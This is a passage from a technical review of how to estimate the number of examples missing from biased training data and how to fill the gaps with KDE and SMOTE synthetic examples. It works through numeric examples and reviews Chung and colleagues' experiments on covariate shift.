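| 1.41 | 674 | 174 |

The bias can also go the other way. In a population where 96% of species appeared 0.6 times on average and 4% appeared 7.2 times, the average estimate was 1,358.

If the bias were the same in every bucket, it would do less harm, because only relative weights matter. But suppose the first and last rows of the table describe two buckets in one dataset. Each is really missing half its items, so they should have equal weights. The paper's rule would give examples in the first bucket 2.4 times as much weight as those in the second. Weighting by (observed + missing)/observed would narrow the gap, to 1.82 against 1.35, but the weights would still be unequal.

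The data cannot set an upper limit on the number missing either. A population may contain any number of items so rare that a sample of realistic size would include none of them. Mao and Lindsay (2007), in *Estimating the number of classes*, proved that confidence intervals for the total are necessarily one-sided, with a lower limit only. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, review a lower bound designed for data in which each source either lists an item or does not. With T sources, it puts the number missing at

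[(T − 1)/T] · f₁²/(2f₂) or more.

If the 100 records in the worked example came from 20 sources, the estimated minimum is 0.95 × 1,600/20 = 76. This is higher than Chao92's point estimate of 68, but both figures are uncertain because only 10 items appear twice.

The upper bound on the missing mass is too loose to help in small buckets. At 99% confidence, the bound used in the 2015 paper is f₁/n + 4.56 × √((ln 300)/n). For 100 records with 40 singletons, this gives 1.49, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. At the same rate of singletons, a bucket needs about 330 records before the bound falls below 1.

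### Groups that leave no singletons

If the population in the worked example also contained 500 people whom no source could reach, the estimate would still be 128, because the data would still consist of 40 singletons, 10 items that appear twice and 10 that appear four times. Rare items indicate how many similar items the same sources narrowly missed, but not how many people had no chance of appearing. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* states that, without further assumptions, the observed lists are "completely uninformative" about the probability of appearing on any list. Eriksson gives an extreme case in which all the animals live in one cave, so an expedition finds either all of them or none.

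Counting duplicates can therefore help estimate how many examples are missing from a group that the sources rarely reach, but not from a group they never reach, which is the case Chung and colleagues stress. Duplicates among the lender's accepted applicants, for example, can't show how many people it rejected for falling below its credit-score cut-off.

Coverage can also be close to 1 when the data are badly out of date. Ten sources that all describe the US population of the 1980s, for example, may overlap almost completely. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the Good–Turing idea to estimate how much of the deployment distribution has too few training examples. From 275 hospital admissions, it estimates that about 95% of the probability lies in diagnosis codes with fewer than five cases. Its definition assumes that the records come from the deployment distribution.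 Without that assumption, f₁/n estimates only how likely the next example from the same sources is to be new.

The buckets also cover only the range between the lowest and highest observed values of the chosen feature, so missing examples outside that range are not counted. In the y = x² example, if the sources sample only from [0, 1], no bucket covers the half of deployment cases that lie between 1 and 2.

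## Generating the missing examples with KDE and SMOTE

After estimating how many examples a bucket is missing, Chung and colleagues generate that many synthetic ones from the bucket's real examples. They considered using the bucket's average values for every missing example but found that this added little. They instead use two generators, KDE and SMOTE, which each pick a real example at random and shift its values.

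### KDE: adding noise to real examples

For n observed points, the KDE density is

p̂(x) = (1/n) Σ (1/hᵈ) · K((x − xᵢ)/h).

Here K is the kernel, the shape of the bump on each point (usually a normal curve), h is the bandwidth and d is the number of features. Sampling from this density does not require calculating it. Ahmad, Kalan and colleagues (2025), in *Concentration and excess risk bounds for imbalanced classification with synthetic oversampling*, give the equivalent procedure:

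1. Pick a real example xᵢ at random.
2. Add noise to get x* = xᵢ + hW, where W is a random draw from the kernel.

Chung and colleagues use a normal kernel and set h by the "normal reference" rule. This gives the width that would estimate the density most accurately, for a large sample, if the data were normally distributed. They cite Henderson and Parmeter (2012), in *Normal reference bandwidths for the general order, multivariate kernel density derivative estimator*, who derive the error formula behind such rules. For a feature with standard deviation σ, the version in *Hns function*, a documentation page for the statistical language R, amounts to

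h = σ · [4/(n(d + 2))]^(1/(d + 4)).

The Python library statsmodels uses the similar formula 1.06 · σ · n^(−1/(d + 4)).

In the earlier example of y = x², the 100 training points are spread evenly over [0, 1] and the deployment cases over [0, 2]. If the generator produces x and y together, d is 2, and the R formula gives a bandwidth of 0.134 for x and 0.138 for y. About 5% of the synthetic points land above x = 1, and another 5% land below 0, where there are no deployment cases. In deployment, 50% of cases are above 1, and generating more synthetic points does not raise the 5% share. Most of the synthetic points above 1 are also close to it. Only 0.4% of all synthetic points exceed 1.2, and about three in a million exceed 1.5.

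The reach shrinks as the training set grows. With 10,000 points, h falls to 0.062 and only 2.5% of synthetic points exceed 1. Fitting a separate KDE in each bucket also shortens the reach, because each bucket covers a narrower range. If the modeller splits the original 100 points into four equal buckets and generates the same number of synthetic points from each, h is 0.042 and 1.7% of the synthetic points exceed 1.

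In other data, the rule makes the bumps too wide. Suppose 100 values of one feature form two clusters centred at 0 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. The overall standard deviation is about 5.1, mostly because the clusters are far apart, so h is about 2.2 and the noise has more than twice the standard deviation of either cluster. Buckets can separate the clusters if the clusters differ in the feature that defines the buckets, but may not if they differ in another feature.

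### SMOTE: interpolating between neighbours

Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), in *SMOTE*, designed their method for classification problems in which one class is rare. It works on the examples of that class:

1. Pick a real example xᵢ.
2. Find its k nearest neighbours, usually five, and pick one of them, xⱼ, at random.
3. Draw a random fraction λ between 0 and 1 and set x* = xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ).

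Chawla and colleagues illustrate this with the point (6, 4) and its neighbour (4, 3). The difference between them is (−2, −1), so λ = 0.5 gives (5, 3.5), halfway between them.

Their pseudocode differs slightly from their description because it draws a new random fraction for each feature, so a synthetic point can fall anywhere in the box with the two parents at opposite corners. Fractions of 0.9 and 0.1 give (4.2, 3.9), whereas the point on the line with a first coordinate of 4.2 is (4.2, 3.1). Chung and colleagues' algorithm also draws a new fraction for each feature. The difference is small when the parents are close together, but when they are far apart, the synthetic points can combine feature values that do not occur together.

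*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) divides SMOTE into six choices, including which examples to start from, how many synthetic points to make from each and where to put them. The original SMOTE makes the same number of points from every example of the rare class. Chung and colleagues vary the number from bucket to bucket and pick starting examples at random.

As written, their algorithm mishandles duplicates because it removes them only after drawing starting examples from the integrated data. An item recorded four times therefore has four times a singleton's chance of being picked, although singletons are supposed to be the best guide to what is missing. Its nearest neighbours also include its three copies, at a distance of zero. In the earlier example of 100 records, where 40 items appear once, 10 twice and 10 four times, about 28% of the synthetic points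 would be exact copies of real examples if k is 5. Removing the duplicates after counting them, but before generating anything, would avoid this.

### Where the labels come from

In classification, Chung and colleagues apply the method to each class separately. Each synthetic point gets the label of the class it was generated from, which is correct only if that class also occurs at that location. Suppose the true label is 1 when x is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and the 100 training points are spread evenly over [0, 1]. A KDE fitted to the 50 examples of class 1 has a bandwidth of 0.07, and about 6% of the points sampled from it fall below 0.5 and are mislabeled. SMOTE makes no such errors here because it interpolates between pairs of class 1 examples, which are all above 0.5.

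SMOTE can mislabel points when a class has a complicated shape. Chawla and colleagues used data on a can being crushed, in which the rare class was the part under pressure. They noted that interpolation could produce points beneath the can's surface, which did not belong to that class. They also suspected that in census data on adults, some features varied so much within the rare class that synthetic points overlapped with the common class.

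In regression, every example has its own label, and Chung and colleagues do not specify how a synthetic example gets one. In *Regression Augmentation With Data-Driven Segmentation*, Alahyari, Mehdipour Ghobadlou and Domaratzki (2025) join the features and the label into one vector, (x, y), and generate both together. They also describe an earlier method, LDAO, that clusters these vectors and fits a KDE to each cluster, much as Chung and colleagues fit one to each bucket.

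A joint KDE determines the average label at every x. If a synthetic point lands at x, the probability that it started from example i is proportional to K((x − xᵢ)/h), so it probably started from an example nearby. When the noise in y averages zero and is independent of the noise in x, the average label is

E[y* | x* = x] = Σ yᵢK((x − xᵢ)/h) / Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h).

This is the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a standard smoother that predicts a label by averaging the training labels near x. Copying the label of the starting example would give the same average. The synthetic labels therefore repeat information from the training labels, as if the modeller had fitted this smoother to them and used it to label the new points.

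In the y = x² example, the averages are as follows.

| x | Average label of KDE points | True label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1.44 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 2.25 |
| 2.0 | 0.97 | 4.00 |

The synthetic labels are averages of training labels, so they cannot exceed the largest training label, which is 1, and they level off where the true curve keeps rising. At x = 1.2, the straight line fitted to the original data predicts 1.03, which is closer to the truth than the average synthetic label of 0.89.

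The formula assumes independent noise, as in the statsmodels version, where each variable has its own kernel. The R formula can instead use the full covariance matrix of the data. Noise that increases x then tends to increase y too, which raises the average label at 1.2 to about 1.15. The label improves because this noise continues the average slope of the training data beyond 1. If the true function stayed flat at 1 from there on, the same training data would still produce a label of 1.15, which would be too high.

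Individual synthetic labels are also noisy, although the original data had no noise. With independent noise, a synthetic label typically differs from the true value, x², by about 0.21. About 15% of the synthetic labels are negative, which is impossible for a square.

SMOTE's labels are much more accurate in this example. If it interpolates x and y with the same fraction, the synthetic point lies on a straight line between two points of the curve. If those parents are D apart in x, the synthetic label is at most D²/4 too high. For example, parents at 0.5 and 0.9 have labels of 0.25 and 0.81, so the point halfway between them gets a label of 0.53 instead of 0.49. If the algorithm draws a separate fraction for the label, that point could get any label from 0.25 to 0.81.

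### How far each method reaches

SMOTE's labels are accurate partly because its synthetic points lie very close to the original ones. The table compares the generators on the 100 training points, where x has a variance of 0.083.

| Generator | Average distance moved in x | Share beyond x = 1 | Variance of synthetic x | Typical label error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDE, independent noise | 0.107 | 5% | 0.101 | 0.21 |
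| SMOTE on the line, k = 5 | 0.008 | 0% | 0.083 | under 0.001 |
| SMOTE in the box, k = 5 | 0.008 | 0% | 0.083 | 0.01 |

KDE moves points more than ten times as far. SMOTE cannot pass the largest observed x, which averages about 0.99 for 100 random draws from [0, 1]. In general, interpolated points always stay within the convex hull of the data, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every observation (Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet, 2024, *Do we need rebalancing strategies?*). The points may not fill the hull. If the data form three clusters at the corners of a triangle and SMOTE connects the clusters, the synthetic points lie near the triangle's edges, leaving its middle empty. The box version can leave the hull, but it cannot exceed the highest or lowest observed value of any feature.

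SMOTE produces too few points near the edge of the data, because it can approach the edge only from the inside. Sakho and colleagues prove that its density falls towards zero there, even when the real data are plentiful up to the edge. Their alternative fits a normal distribution to an example and its neighbours and samples new points from that distribution, so the points can fall outside the convex hull of the data.

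A gap inside the observed range is a better case for KDE. Suppose deployment covers [0, 1] evenly, but the 100 training points come only from [0, 0.4] and [0.6, 1]. A KDE fitted to all 100 puts about 13% of its generated points in the gap, which holds 20% of deployment cases. At x = 0.5, the generated points have an average label of 0.29, fairly close to the true 0.25, because there are training labels on both sides. SMOTE with k = 5 puts no points in the gap, because every training point's nearest neighbours lie on its own side. Pairs that span the gap appear only when k exceeds about 25.

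A larger k therefore lets SMOTE cross wider gaps, which is why Chung and colleagues call a high k "more aggressive". It also lengthens the lines between parents, and longer lines are more likely to pass through places where the label is wrong or real cases never occur. Kamalov, Sulieman and Pedrycz (2026), in *Theoretical Convergence of SMOTE-Generated Samples*, recommend k = 1 because it reproduces the original distribution fastest as the sample grows. Under covariate shift, however, SMOTE reproduces the biased distribution, p'(x).

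A wider bandwidth spreads KDE's points farther but makes their labels less accurate. Raising h from 0.134 to 0.5 in the original example puts about 20% of the points beyond x = 1, and as many below 0. But the average label at x = 1.2 falls from 0.89 to 0.53, because the points there are now generated from examples with smaller x. No bandwidth corrects both the share of points beyond 1 and their labels.

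### Spread and the number of features

KDE always widens the data. The noise is independent of the starting example, so the variance of each feature rises from σ² to σ² + h². Interpolation usually narrows them. If the two parents were independent draws with the same variance, the variance of a synthetic point would be

E[(1 − λ)² + λ²] · σ² = (1/3 + 1/3) · σ² = (2/3) · σ².

Blagus and Lusa (2013) derived this result in *SMOTE for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data*. They treated neighbours as independent, which is plausible when there are very many features, because an example's nearest neighbour is then hardly nearer than any other example. Their simulations supported the assumption for high-dimensional data but contradicted it for data with few features. If the parents have a correlation of ρ, the factor becomes (2 + ρ)/3. In the y = x² example the neighbours are almost identical, so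 the variance falls by less than 1%.

Drawing a new fraction for each feature also weakens correlations. If the parents are independent, the covariance between any two features halves while their variances fall to two thirds of their original values, so the correlation falls by a quarter. If the label is also generated, its correlation with each feature weakens in the same way.

*Supervised Machine Learning Based Noninvasive Prediction of Atrial Flutter Mechanism*, a study of heart-rhythm data, restores the lost variance by multiplying each random step by 3/2. A third of the synthetic points then land beyond the neighbour, by up to half the distance between the original point and that neighbour. The method can therefore extrapolate past the largest observed value, but only over short distances when neighbours are close.

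KDE and SMOTE both place synthetic points farther from the originals as the number of features grows. In the table, n is 100 and d is the number of values generated per point, including the label if the method generates it. The last column is (k/n)^(1/d). For d of 2 or more, Sakho and colleagues give this as the order of magnitude of the distance SMOTE moves a point, relative to the size of the region containing the data.

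| d | KDE bandwidth, in standard deviations | Increase in variance from KDE | Scale of SMOTE's moves, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46 | 22% | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 32% | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 44% | 0.74 |
| 50 | 0.88 | 77% | 0.94 |

With 50 features, KDE adds noise to all of them at once, and the noise is almost as large as each feature's natural variation. Where features are closely related, independent noise breaks the relation, for example by making a person taller and lighter at the same time. SMOTE on the line between neighbours preserves linear relations between features but pulls the points towards the centre of the data. Averaging pixel values blurs images, as in Chung and colleagues' synthetic cats.

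With few features, SMOTE and KDE differ more as the number of examples grows. Ahmad and colleagues calculate that SMOTE with k = 5 corresponds to a KDE bandwidth of order n^(−1/d), while the normal reference rule gives a bandwidth of order n^(−1/(d + 4)). With d = 2 features, increasing n from 100 to 10,000 examples shrinks SMOTE's equivalent bandwidth by a factor of ten but roughly halves the normal reference bandwidth.

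### Categorical features

Neither noise nor interpolation makes sense for a category. If a dataset codes three cities as 1, 2 and 3, interpolating halfway between a car from city 1 and a car from city 3 gives a car from city 2. Chawla and colleagues proposed two variants of SMOTE for categorical data. SMOTE-NC, for a mixture of numbers and categories, interpolates the numbers and gives each categorical feature its most common value among the k neighbours. To find those neighbours, it counts each categorical mismatch as a difference equal to the median of the numerical features' standard deviations. SMOTE-N, for categories alone, finds neighbours using a distance based on how similarly two values are distributed across the classes, and again takes a majority vote.

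SMOTE-NC chooses categories by a vote among neighbours, which is a poor way to recover missing examples. A category that is rare everywhere is seldom the most common among five neighbours, so it makes up an even smaller share of the synthetic data than of the biased sample. If speakers of a minority language are scattered thinly through a survey, SMOTE-NC will generate almost none of them.

KDE can handle categories with a different kind of kernel, which keeps the observed category most of the time and occasionally switches to another. The statsmodels library provides such kernels for ordered and unordered categories. But its normal reference rule sets each variable's bandwidth from the standard deviation of its numerical codes. For unordered categories those codes are arbitrary, so renumbering the cities could change how often the generator switches between them.

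### When classes receive different numbers of points

Synthetic points can change p(y|x) in the training set even when all their labels are correct. If generating them multiplies the number of class 1 examples by m₁ and the number of class 0 examples by m₀, without changing the distribution of x within each class, it multiplies the odds of class 1 at every x by m₁/m₀.

Class balancing does this deliberately. If class 1 makes up 10% of the data, balancing the classes multiplies its odds by nine, and a case with a 15% chance of belonging to class 1 appears to have a 61% chance. Ahmad and colleagues show that the best classifier for the balanced problem predicts the rare class whenever its true probability exceeds its share of the data, here 10%, instead of 50%. This can be useful if missing a rare case is especially harmful, but the predicted probabilities are wrong for deployment. Intharah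 and colleagues report that independent studies have found this kind of error.

Applying Chung and colleagues' technique to each class separately can have an effect similar to balancing the classes, although that is not their aim. When selection depends on x alone, both classes lose the same fraction of their members at any given x, so in a narrow enough bucket they should grow by the same factor. Suppose a bucket contains 70 examples of class 0 and 30 of class 1, and half of each class is missing. Adding the correct numbers, 70 and 30, would keep class 1 at 30%. If the estimate for class 1 is 60 instead of 30, its share rises to 39%.

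Errors of this size are plausible, because splitting a bucket by class leaves fewer duplicates for each estimate. The modeller could instead estimate one total per bucket and divide it between the classes in their observed proportions, which would keep the class shares in each bucket unchanged. KDE could still blur the boundary between the classes within a bucket.

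## When synthetic examples amount to conservative oversampling

Generating synthetic examples changes each region's share of the training data, which can correct covariate shift. It also spreads the data out around the real examples. This smoothing can raise or lower test error, but it adds no information about deployment.

### The density of the augmented data

Suppose the training set holds n examples with density p'(x). In each bucket b, the modeller adds m_b synthetic points, which the generator draws from a density q_b(x). The model then learns from data with the density

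p_aug(x) = [n p'(x) + Σ m_b q_b(x)] / (n + Σ m_b).

Write M for the total number of synthetic points and q̄(x) for their overall density, Σ m_b q_b(x)/M. Subtracting p'(x) from both sides gives

p_aug(x) − p'(x) = [M/(n + M)] · [q̄(x) − p'(x)].

The training distribution therefore changes a lot only if the synthetic points are both numerous and distributed differently from the real ones. Adding 50 synthetic points to 1,000 real examples can't change any region's share of the data by more than 50/1,050, or about 4.8 percentage points. If the synthetic points have the same distribution as the real ones, the training distribution stays the same no matter how many are added.

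Both KDE and SMOTE build q_b from the bucket's real examples. *Generalized Oversampling for Learning from Imbalanced datasets and Associated Theory* (2023) gives a weighted kernel density formula that covers both kinds of generator, and notes that statisticians call sampling from a KDE the smoothed bootstrap. In a bucket with c_b real examples, the generator places an average of m_b/c_b synthetic points close to each one. That ratio determines the new mix of cases, and how far the points spread around each example determines the smoothing.

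### Adding points in proportion

Suppose every bucket receives r synthetic points per real example, so that m_b = r · c_b. If the clouds are narrow, q_b is close to the density of the real data in the bucket, and Σ m_b q_b(x) is close to r · n · p'(x). The factor 1 + r then cancels, so p_aug(x) ≈ p'(x). In the earlier sample of 900 examples from region A and 100 from region B, adding 450 points to A and 50 to B leaves B with 150 of 1,500 examples, still 10%.

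Chung and colleagues write that their method "effectively becomes a conservative oversampling" when examples are missing at random and no small bucket has a high concentration of them. This is the right outcome if there is no covariate shift, because the mix needs no correction. But the outcome depends on accurate counts. If the estimate for B were 150 instead of 50, B's share would rise to 250/1,600, or 15.6%, and the method would create a shift where none existed.

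With very narrow clouds, adding points in proportion is almost the same as copying the whole dataset. Copying every example the same number of times leaves every model's average loss unchanged, so least squares returns the same line. But a fixed penalty on large parameters has less influence when the loss is summed, a case's five nearest neighbours may be copies of only two or three real examples, and software that treats the rows as independent reports standard errors that are too small.

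SMOTE gets closer to plain copying as the data grow. Kamalov and colleagues prove this by showing that, as n increases, the k-th neighbour of the starting example eventually falls within any fixed distance of it, however small. The synthetic point lies between the two, so it is within that distance too. In their tests on carbon monoxide readings and Californian incomes, the difference between the synthetic and the full data shrank steadily as the samples grew. Sakho and colleagues emphasise the drawback that, with k fixed at 5, the synthetic points approach the examples they started from, whereas a fresh sample from the same distribution would contain new cases.

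The bucketing algorithm widens buckets in thin regions until their coverage reaches the threshold θ, so it can produce proportional additions even when there is a real shift. For example, if every bucket closes at a coverage of exactly 0.5 and the items within each bucket are equally easy to find, then m_b = c_b, so every bucket doubles and the mix stays the same.

### Adding points to thin buckets

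If the ratio m_b/c_b varies between buckets and the clouds are narrow, the density in bucket b becomes approximately

p_aug(x) ≈ p'(x) · [(c_b + m_b)/c_b] · [n/(n + M)].

The last factor is the same everywhere, so adding the points amounts to importance weighting plus smoothing. Each real example in bucket b gets the weight (c_b + m_b)/c_b, as the duplicate counts imply. Adding 800 points to B and none to A gives each region 900 examples, which raises B's share from 10% to 50%.

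A single weight per bucket cannot correct a shift within the bucket. Suppose B has two halves that are equally common in deployment, but 90 of its 100 training examples come from one half and 10 from the other. The 800 synthetic points follow the same 90:10 split. The underrepresented half grows from 1% to 5% of the training data, but it should make up 25%.

The 800 points also get their labels from only 100 real ones. Copying the labels of 800 randomly chosen B examples gives an effective sample size of about 331, below the 360 that exact weights give, because some examples are chosen more often than others by chance. An analyst who treated all 1,800 rows as independent would report a standard error less than half its true size. Intharah and colleagues cite Blagus and Lusa's related finding that SMOTE introduces correlation between samples.

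The error bounds of Ahmad and colleagues show that generating more synthetic points helps little. Their theorems compare the average loss on m synthetic points with the average loss in the population that supplied the n₁ real examples of a rare class. The bounds contain terms of order 1/√m and 1/√n₁, plus a smoothing term that grows with h for KDE and with k/n₁ for SMOTE. Raising m from 800 to 80,000 cuts 1/√m from 0.035 to 0.0035, but with 100 real examples 1/√n₁ stays at 0.1. The same reasoning applies to a bucket if its real examples are a random sample of the deployment cases there, which they are not in the example with two unequal halves.

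Extra copies can still work better than weights, though not because they add information. Large models usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters using only one or a few examples at a time. If B examples are rare and have large weights, the model occasionally takes a very large step. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, show that weighting and resampling give the same expected loss but different variation from step to step.

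An and colleagues illustrate this with a sample split 90:10 from a population split 40:60, and a loss function with two minima, the better of which suits the under-sampled group. At a learning rate of 0.5, weighted training that started near the better minimum soon moved to the worse one, while training on resampled data stayed near the better one. Their formulas imply that each step multiplies the expected squared distance from the better minimum by 1.30 with weights and by 0.55 with resampling. But they resampled real examples, so random oversampling has this advantage too. An experiment in which synthetic points beat weights therefore does not, by itself, show that the synthetic values were useful.

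### Leaving empty regions empty

Where p'(x) is zero, there are no examples to weight or copy. The only data there come from clouds that spill over from neighbouring regions, and their share of the training set is

[M/(n + M)] · (fraction of synthetic points that land there).

In the y = x² example, about 5% of the KDE points fall above x = 1. Adding as many synthetic points as real ones gives that region 2.5% of the training data, and adding more can't raise its share above 5%. Generating points only from the top quarter of the training range, with a bandwidth fitted to that quarter, would raise the limit to only about 7%. A narrow gap between two observed regions is an exception, because KDE can add points to it from both sides.

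Chung and colleagues say their method works well only if the bias is systematic and the missing examples resemble the rarely observed ones. If the bias isn't systematic, the method adds examples roughly in proportion to the existing data, so the mix hardly changes. The generator also needs similar training examples to start from, so they expect little benefit when a model needs extreme outliers or the long tail of the missing distribution.

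### How smoothing changes the fitted model

Suppose KDE adds noise ε to x, with mean zero and variance h², and any noise in the label is independent of it. For a straight line a + bx, the expected squared loss on the synthetic points is, apart from a constant,

E[(y − a − b(x + ε))²] = E[(y − a − bx)²] + b²h².

The noise has the same effect as a penalty on steep slopes. The slope that minimises this expression is

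b = Cov(x, y) / [Var(x) + h²],

which is ridge regression, a standard method for shrinking coefficients towards zero. Chapelle, Weston and colleagues, in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, derive this equivalence as a special case of replacing each training example with a small distribution around it.

When y = x² and the training inputs cover [0, 1], the covariance and the variance are both 1/12. With 100 examples, the normal reference rule gives h = 0.134, so a line fitted only to KDE points has a slope of

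0.0833/(0.0833 + 0.0180) = 0.82.

| Data used to fit the line | Slope | Mean squared error on [0, 2] (deployment) |
|---|---|---|
| Real examples only | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Equal numbers of real and KDE points | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| KDE points only | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Deployment data | 2.00 | 0.089 |

Smoothing moves the slope away from 2 and increases the deployment error by up to a third. KDE noise that follows the full covariance matrix of x and y leaves the slope at 1, because it raises the covariance and the variance by the same factor. SMOTE also leaves it at about 1, because its synthetic points stay close to the original ones. None of these generators brings the line closer to the one that fits the deployment data.

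Smoothing also makes the quadratic model worse, though it needed no correction. When the model is fitted only to the KDE points, it predicts about 2.5 at x = 2 instead of 4, and its deployment error rises from 0 to 0.34.

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, extends the result to neural networks and other smooth models. With squared loss and small input noise, training on noisy data is equivalent to adding a penalty proportional to

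h² · ∫ (df/dx)² p'(x) dx.

With several inputs, the penalty sums the squared derivatives. Bishop's full expansion also contains a second-derivative term, but it vanishes at the best fit, to the order of the approximation. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (Wiemann and Melchior, 2026) instead describes Gaussian noise as a penalty on curvature. A straight line has no curvature, so noise flattens it only through the first-derivative term. The first-derivative penalty is an average over the training distribution p'(x), so the deployment distribution does not affect it.

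### When smoothing lowers test error

A penalty on steepness helps when a model would otherwise fit chance patterns. Suppose the true relation is a straight line and the labels are noisy. Multiplying the fitted slope by 0.82 biases it but reduces its variance. The slope's expected squared error falls if its standard error exceeds about 31% of the true slope, as it may in a small sample. With enough data, the standard error drops below that level, and the same smoothing increases the expected error.

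This threshold is the same for training inputs on [0, 1] and deployment inputs on [0, 2]. An error in the slope adds seven times as much to the loss in deployment because the inputs lie farther from the centre of the training data, so any gain from smoothing is seven times larger. But a modeller with no covariate shift would have the same reason to smooth.

Chapelle and colleagues found benefits of this kind in breast cancer data with 30 features. They compared their noise method, which spread the noise more widely where examples were sparse, with a standard regularised classifier, the soft-margin support vector machine. With 10 training examples, error was 9.6% for the noise method and 11.1% for the standard classifier. With 80, the errors were 3.7% and 4.0%. The advantage did not shrink with more data on handwritten digits, where the method beat a classifier without this regularisation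 by 0.8 percentage points with 500 training examples and by 1.0 with 2,000.

Recent theory explains augmentation in general in a similar way. Morisset, Durmus and Hardy (2026), in *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation*, study models that minimise a weighted mix of the losses on real and altered examples. The altered examples act as a penalty that is strongest in the directions they vary most. In the paper's simulations, this substantially reduced variance without always increasing bias when the model had the wrong form. The analysis assumes that test cases come from the same distribution as the training data, so the benefit does not depend on any shift.

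Smoothing can also help when deployment data do differ from the training data. In *Noise Injection*, Mai and Hall (2025) trained a network to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia on 509 chest X-rays from one Spanish hospital network. Adding several kinds of image noise during training raised average accuracy on images from other sources from 71.4% to 79.2%, while accuracy on images from the original sources stayed at about 77%. Mai and Hall attribute the lower accuracy on other sources to shortcuts, which are features of a hospital's images that happen to predict the diagnosis in the training data. Noise makes some of these features harder for the network to use.

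This substantial gain did not come from changing the mix of patients, since noise was added to all the training images. The noise also imitated known variations in X-ray images, whereas the normal reference rule sets KDE noise from the spread of the training data. When Mai and Hall took images for the two diagnoses from unrelated hospital networks, noise still helped, but a large gap remained between performance on familiar and unfamiliar sources.

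### Why smoothing does not correct the shift

In the straight-line example, a penalty λb² gives a slope of (1/12)/(1/12 + λ). Reaching the deployment slope of 2 would require λ = −1/24, which would favor steeper slopes. Adding noise cannot produce a negative λ, because the variance of noise is never negative.

Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, show that negative penalties can be best in more general settings. In one simulation, the deployment coefficients are twice the training ones, and the best penalty is negative. They treat this doubling as a change in the relation between x and y. Covariate shift has the same effect when a straight line is fitted to a curve, because the best slope doubles from 1 to 2 although the curve has not changed. In a test on handwritten digits, the best penalty fell from 1.03 to −0.48 as they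 removed three of the ten digits from the test data.

Patil and colleagues prove that the best penalty under covariate shift is never negative if the model is linear, the true coefficients stay the same and there are more examples than features. If the true coefficients are also random, with no preferred direction, the best penalty depends on the noise, the number of features and the number of examples, but not on the deployment distribution. Ordinary tuning on the training data can then find the right amount of smoothing, and KDE gives no special advantage in handling the shift.

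Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Real Data*, give a bound on test error that separates the shift from the regularising effect of synthetic data. If synthetic data receive a share λ of the total weight, the bound includes, up to a common factor,

λ · (distance from synthetic to target) + (1 − λ) · (distance from training to target).

Distance here means the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one distribution's points would have to move to match another. If the generator imitates the training data, the real and synthetic inputs are almost equally far from the target, so changing λ hardly affects the sum. For inputs on [0, 1] and a target on [0, 2], the distance to the target is 0.58 for the real inputs and 0.56 for the KDE inputs.

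In Shidani and colleagues' brain-scan experiments, synthetic images helped a model trained on one research contractor's scans work on another's. But the image generator had been trained on the second contractor's scans. When the team made the synthetic images noisier, and so less like those scans, adding more real scans from the first contractor could work better.

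## Experiments on deliberately and naturally biased samples

Chung, Upfal and colleagues, who proposed this remedy, also ran the first tests of it. *Unknown Examples & Machine Learning Model Generalization* (2018) compares models trained on the original data with models trained on weighted data or on data with added KDE or SMOTE points. The 2019 revision uses different tests and reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Most results in both versions appear only in charts, so the direction of an effect is usually clearer than its size.

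### Samples biased on purpose

In the Auto MPG dataset, the task is to predict a car's fuel consumption from features such as its weight. Chung and colleagues took most of their training examples from one of three "cities", which are apparently the dataset's codes for a car's origin (American, European or Japanese). They tested on cars from all three and repeated this 20 times. Cars from the other two origins were rare in training but not absent, so the bias left regions with few training examples, which the method is meant to fill.

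They created duplicates by sampling the cars with replacement, as if several sources had listed the same cars. These conditions are nearly ideal for the counting step, because the draws are independent and every duplicate matches exactly.

In the 2019 version, KDE did best, SMOTE made little difference and weighting did worst. The 2018 results for the same design are a reason to be cautious about that ranking. With the full training set, no method gave a clearly lower test error than training on the original data, although KDE did narrow the generalisation gap. Weighting's test error was so high that Chung and colleagues left it off the chart to keep the scale readable.

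The 2018 version also has results for the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict from 14 features whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The training sample slightly over-represented people with more education. The measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) with recall (the share of actual positives that are predicted as positive). SMOTE improved logistic regression considerably. Random forests did better than the other models even on the original data and gained less from SMOTE, which fits Bayram and Ahmed's finding that random forests were the most robust classifier in simulations with two features.

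On the same data, two forms of importance weighting that use the test inputs did no better than training on the original data. Chung and colleagues suspected that the training and test data had similar distributions. If so, SMOTE cannot have helped by correcting covariate shift.

A change in the class proportions could explain the improvement. The method makes a separate estimate for each class, so it can raise the share of high earners in the training data. The model then predicts high earnings more often. Suppose 240 of 1,000 people earn more than $50,000. A model that finds 130 of them and wrongly labels 40 other people as high earners has an F1 score of 0.63 and an accuracy of 85%. A model that finds 180 and wrongly labels 110 has a higher F1 score, 0.68, but an accuracy of only 83%. The 2019 version describes the Adult experiment without giving a result.

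The 2019 version adds a test on 25,000 images of cats and dogs. The training data contained black dogs and non-black cats, so colour reliably predicted the species in training but not in testing. This is still covariate shift, because a given picture would have the same label in both settings. Importance weighting with unlabelled test images helped slightly, and synthetic images placed by Chung and colleagues' method helped more. Synthetic images placed at random did not help.

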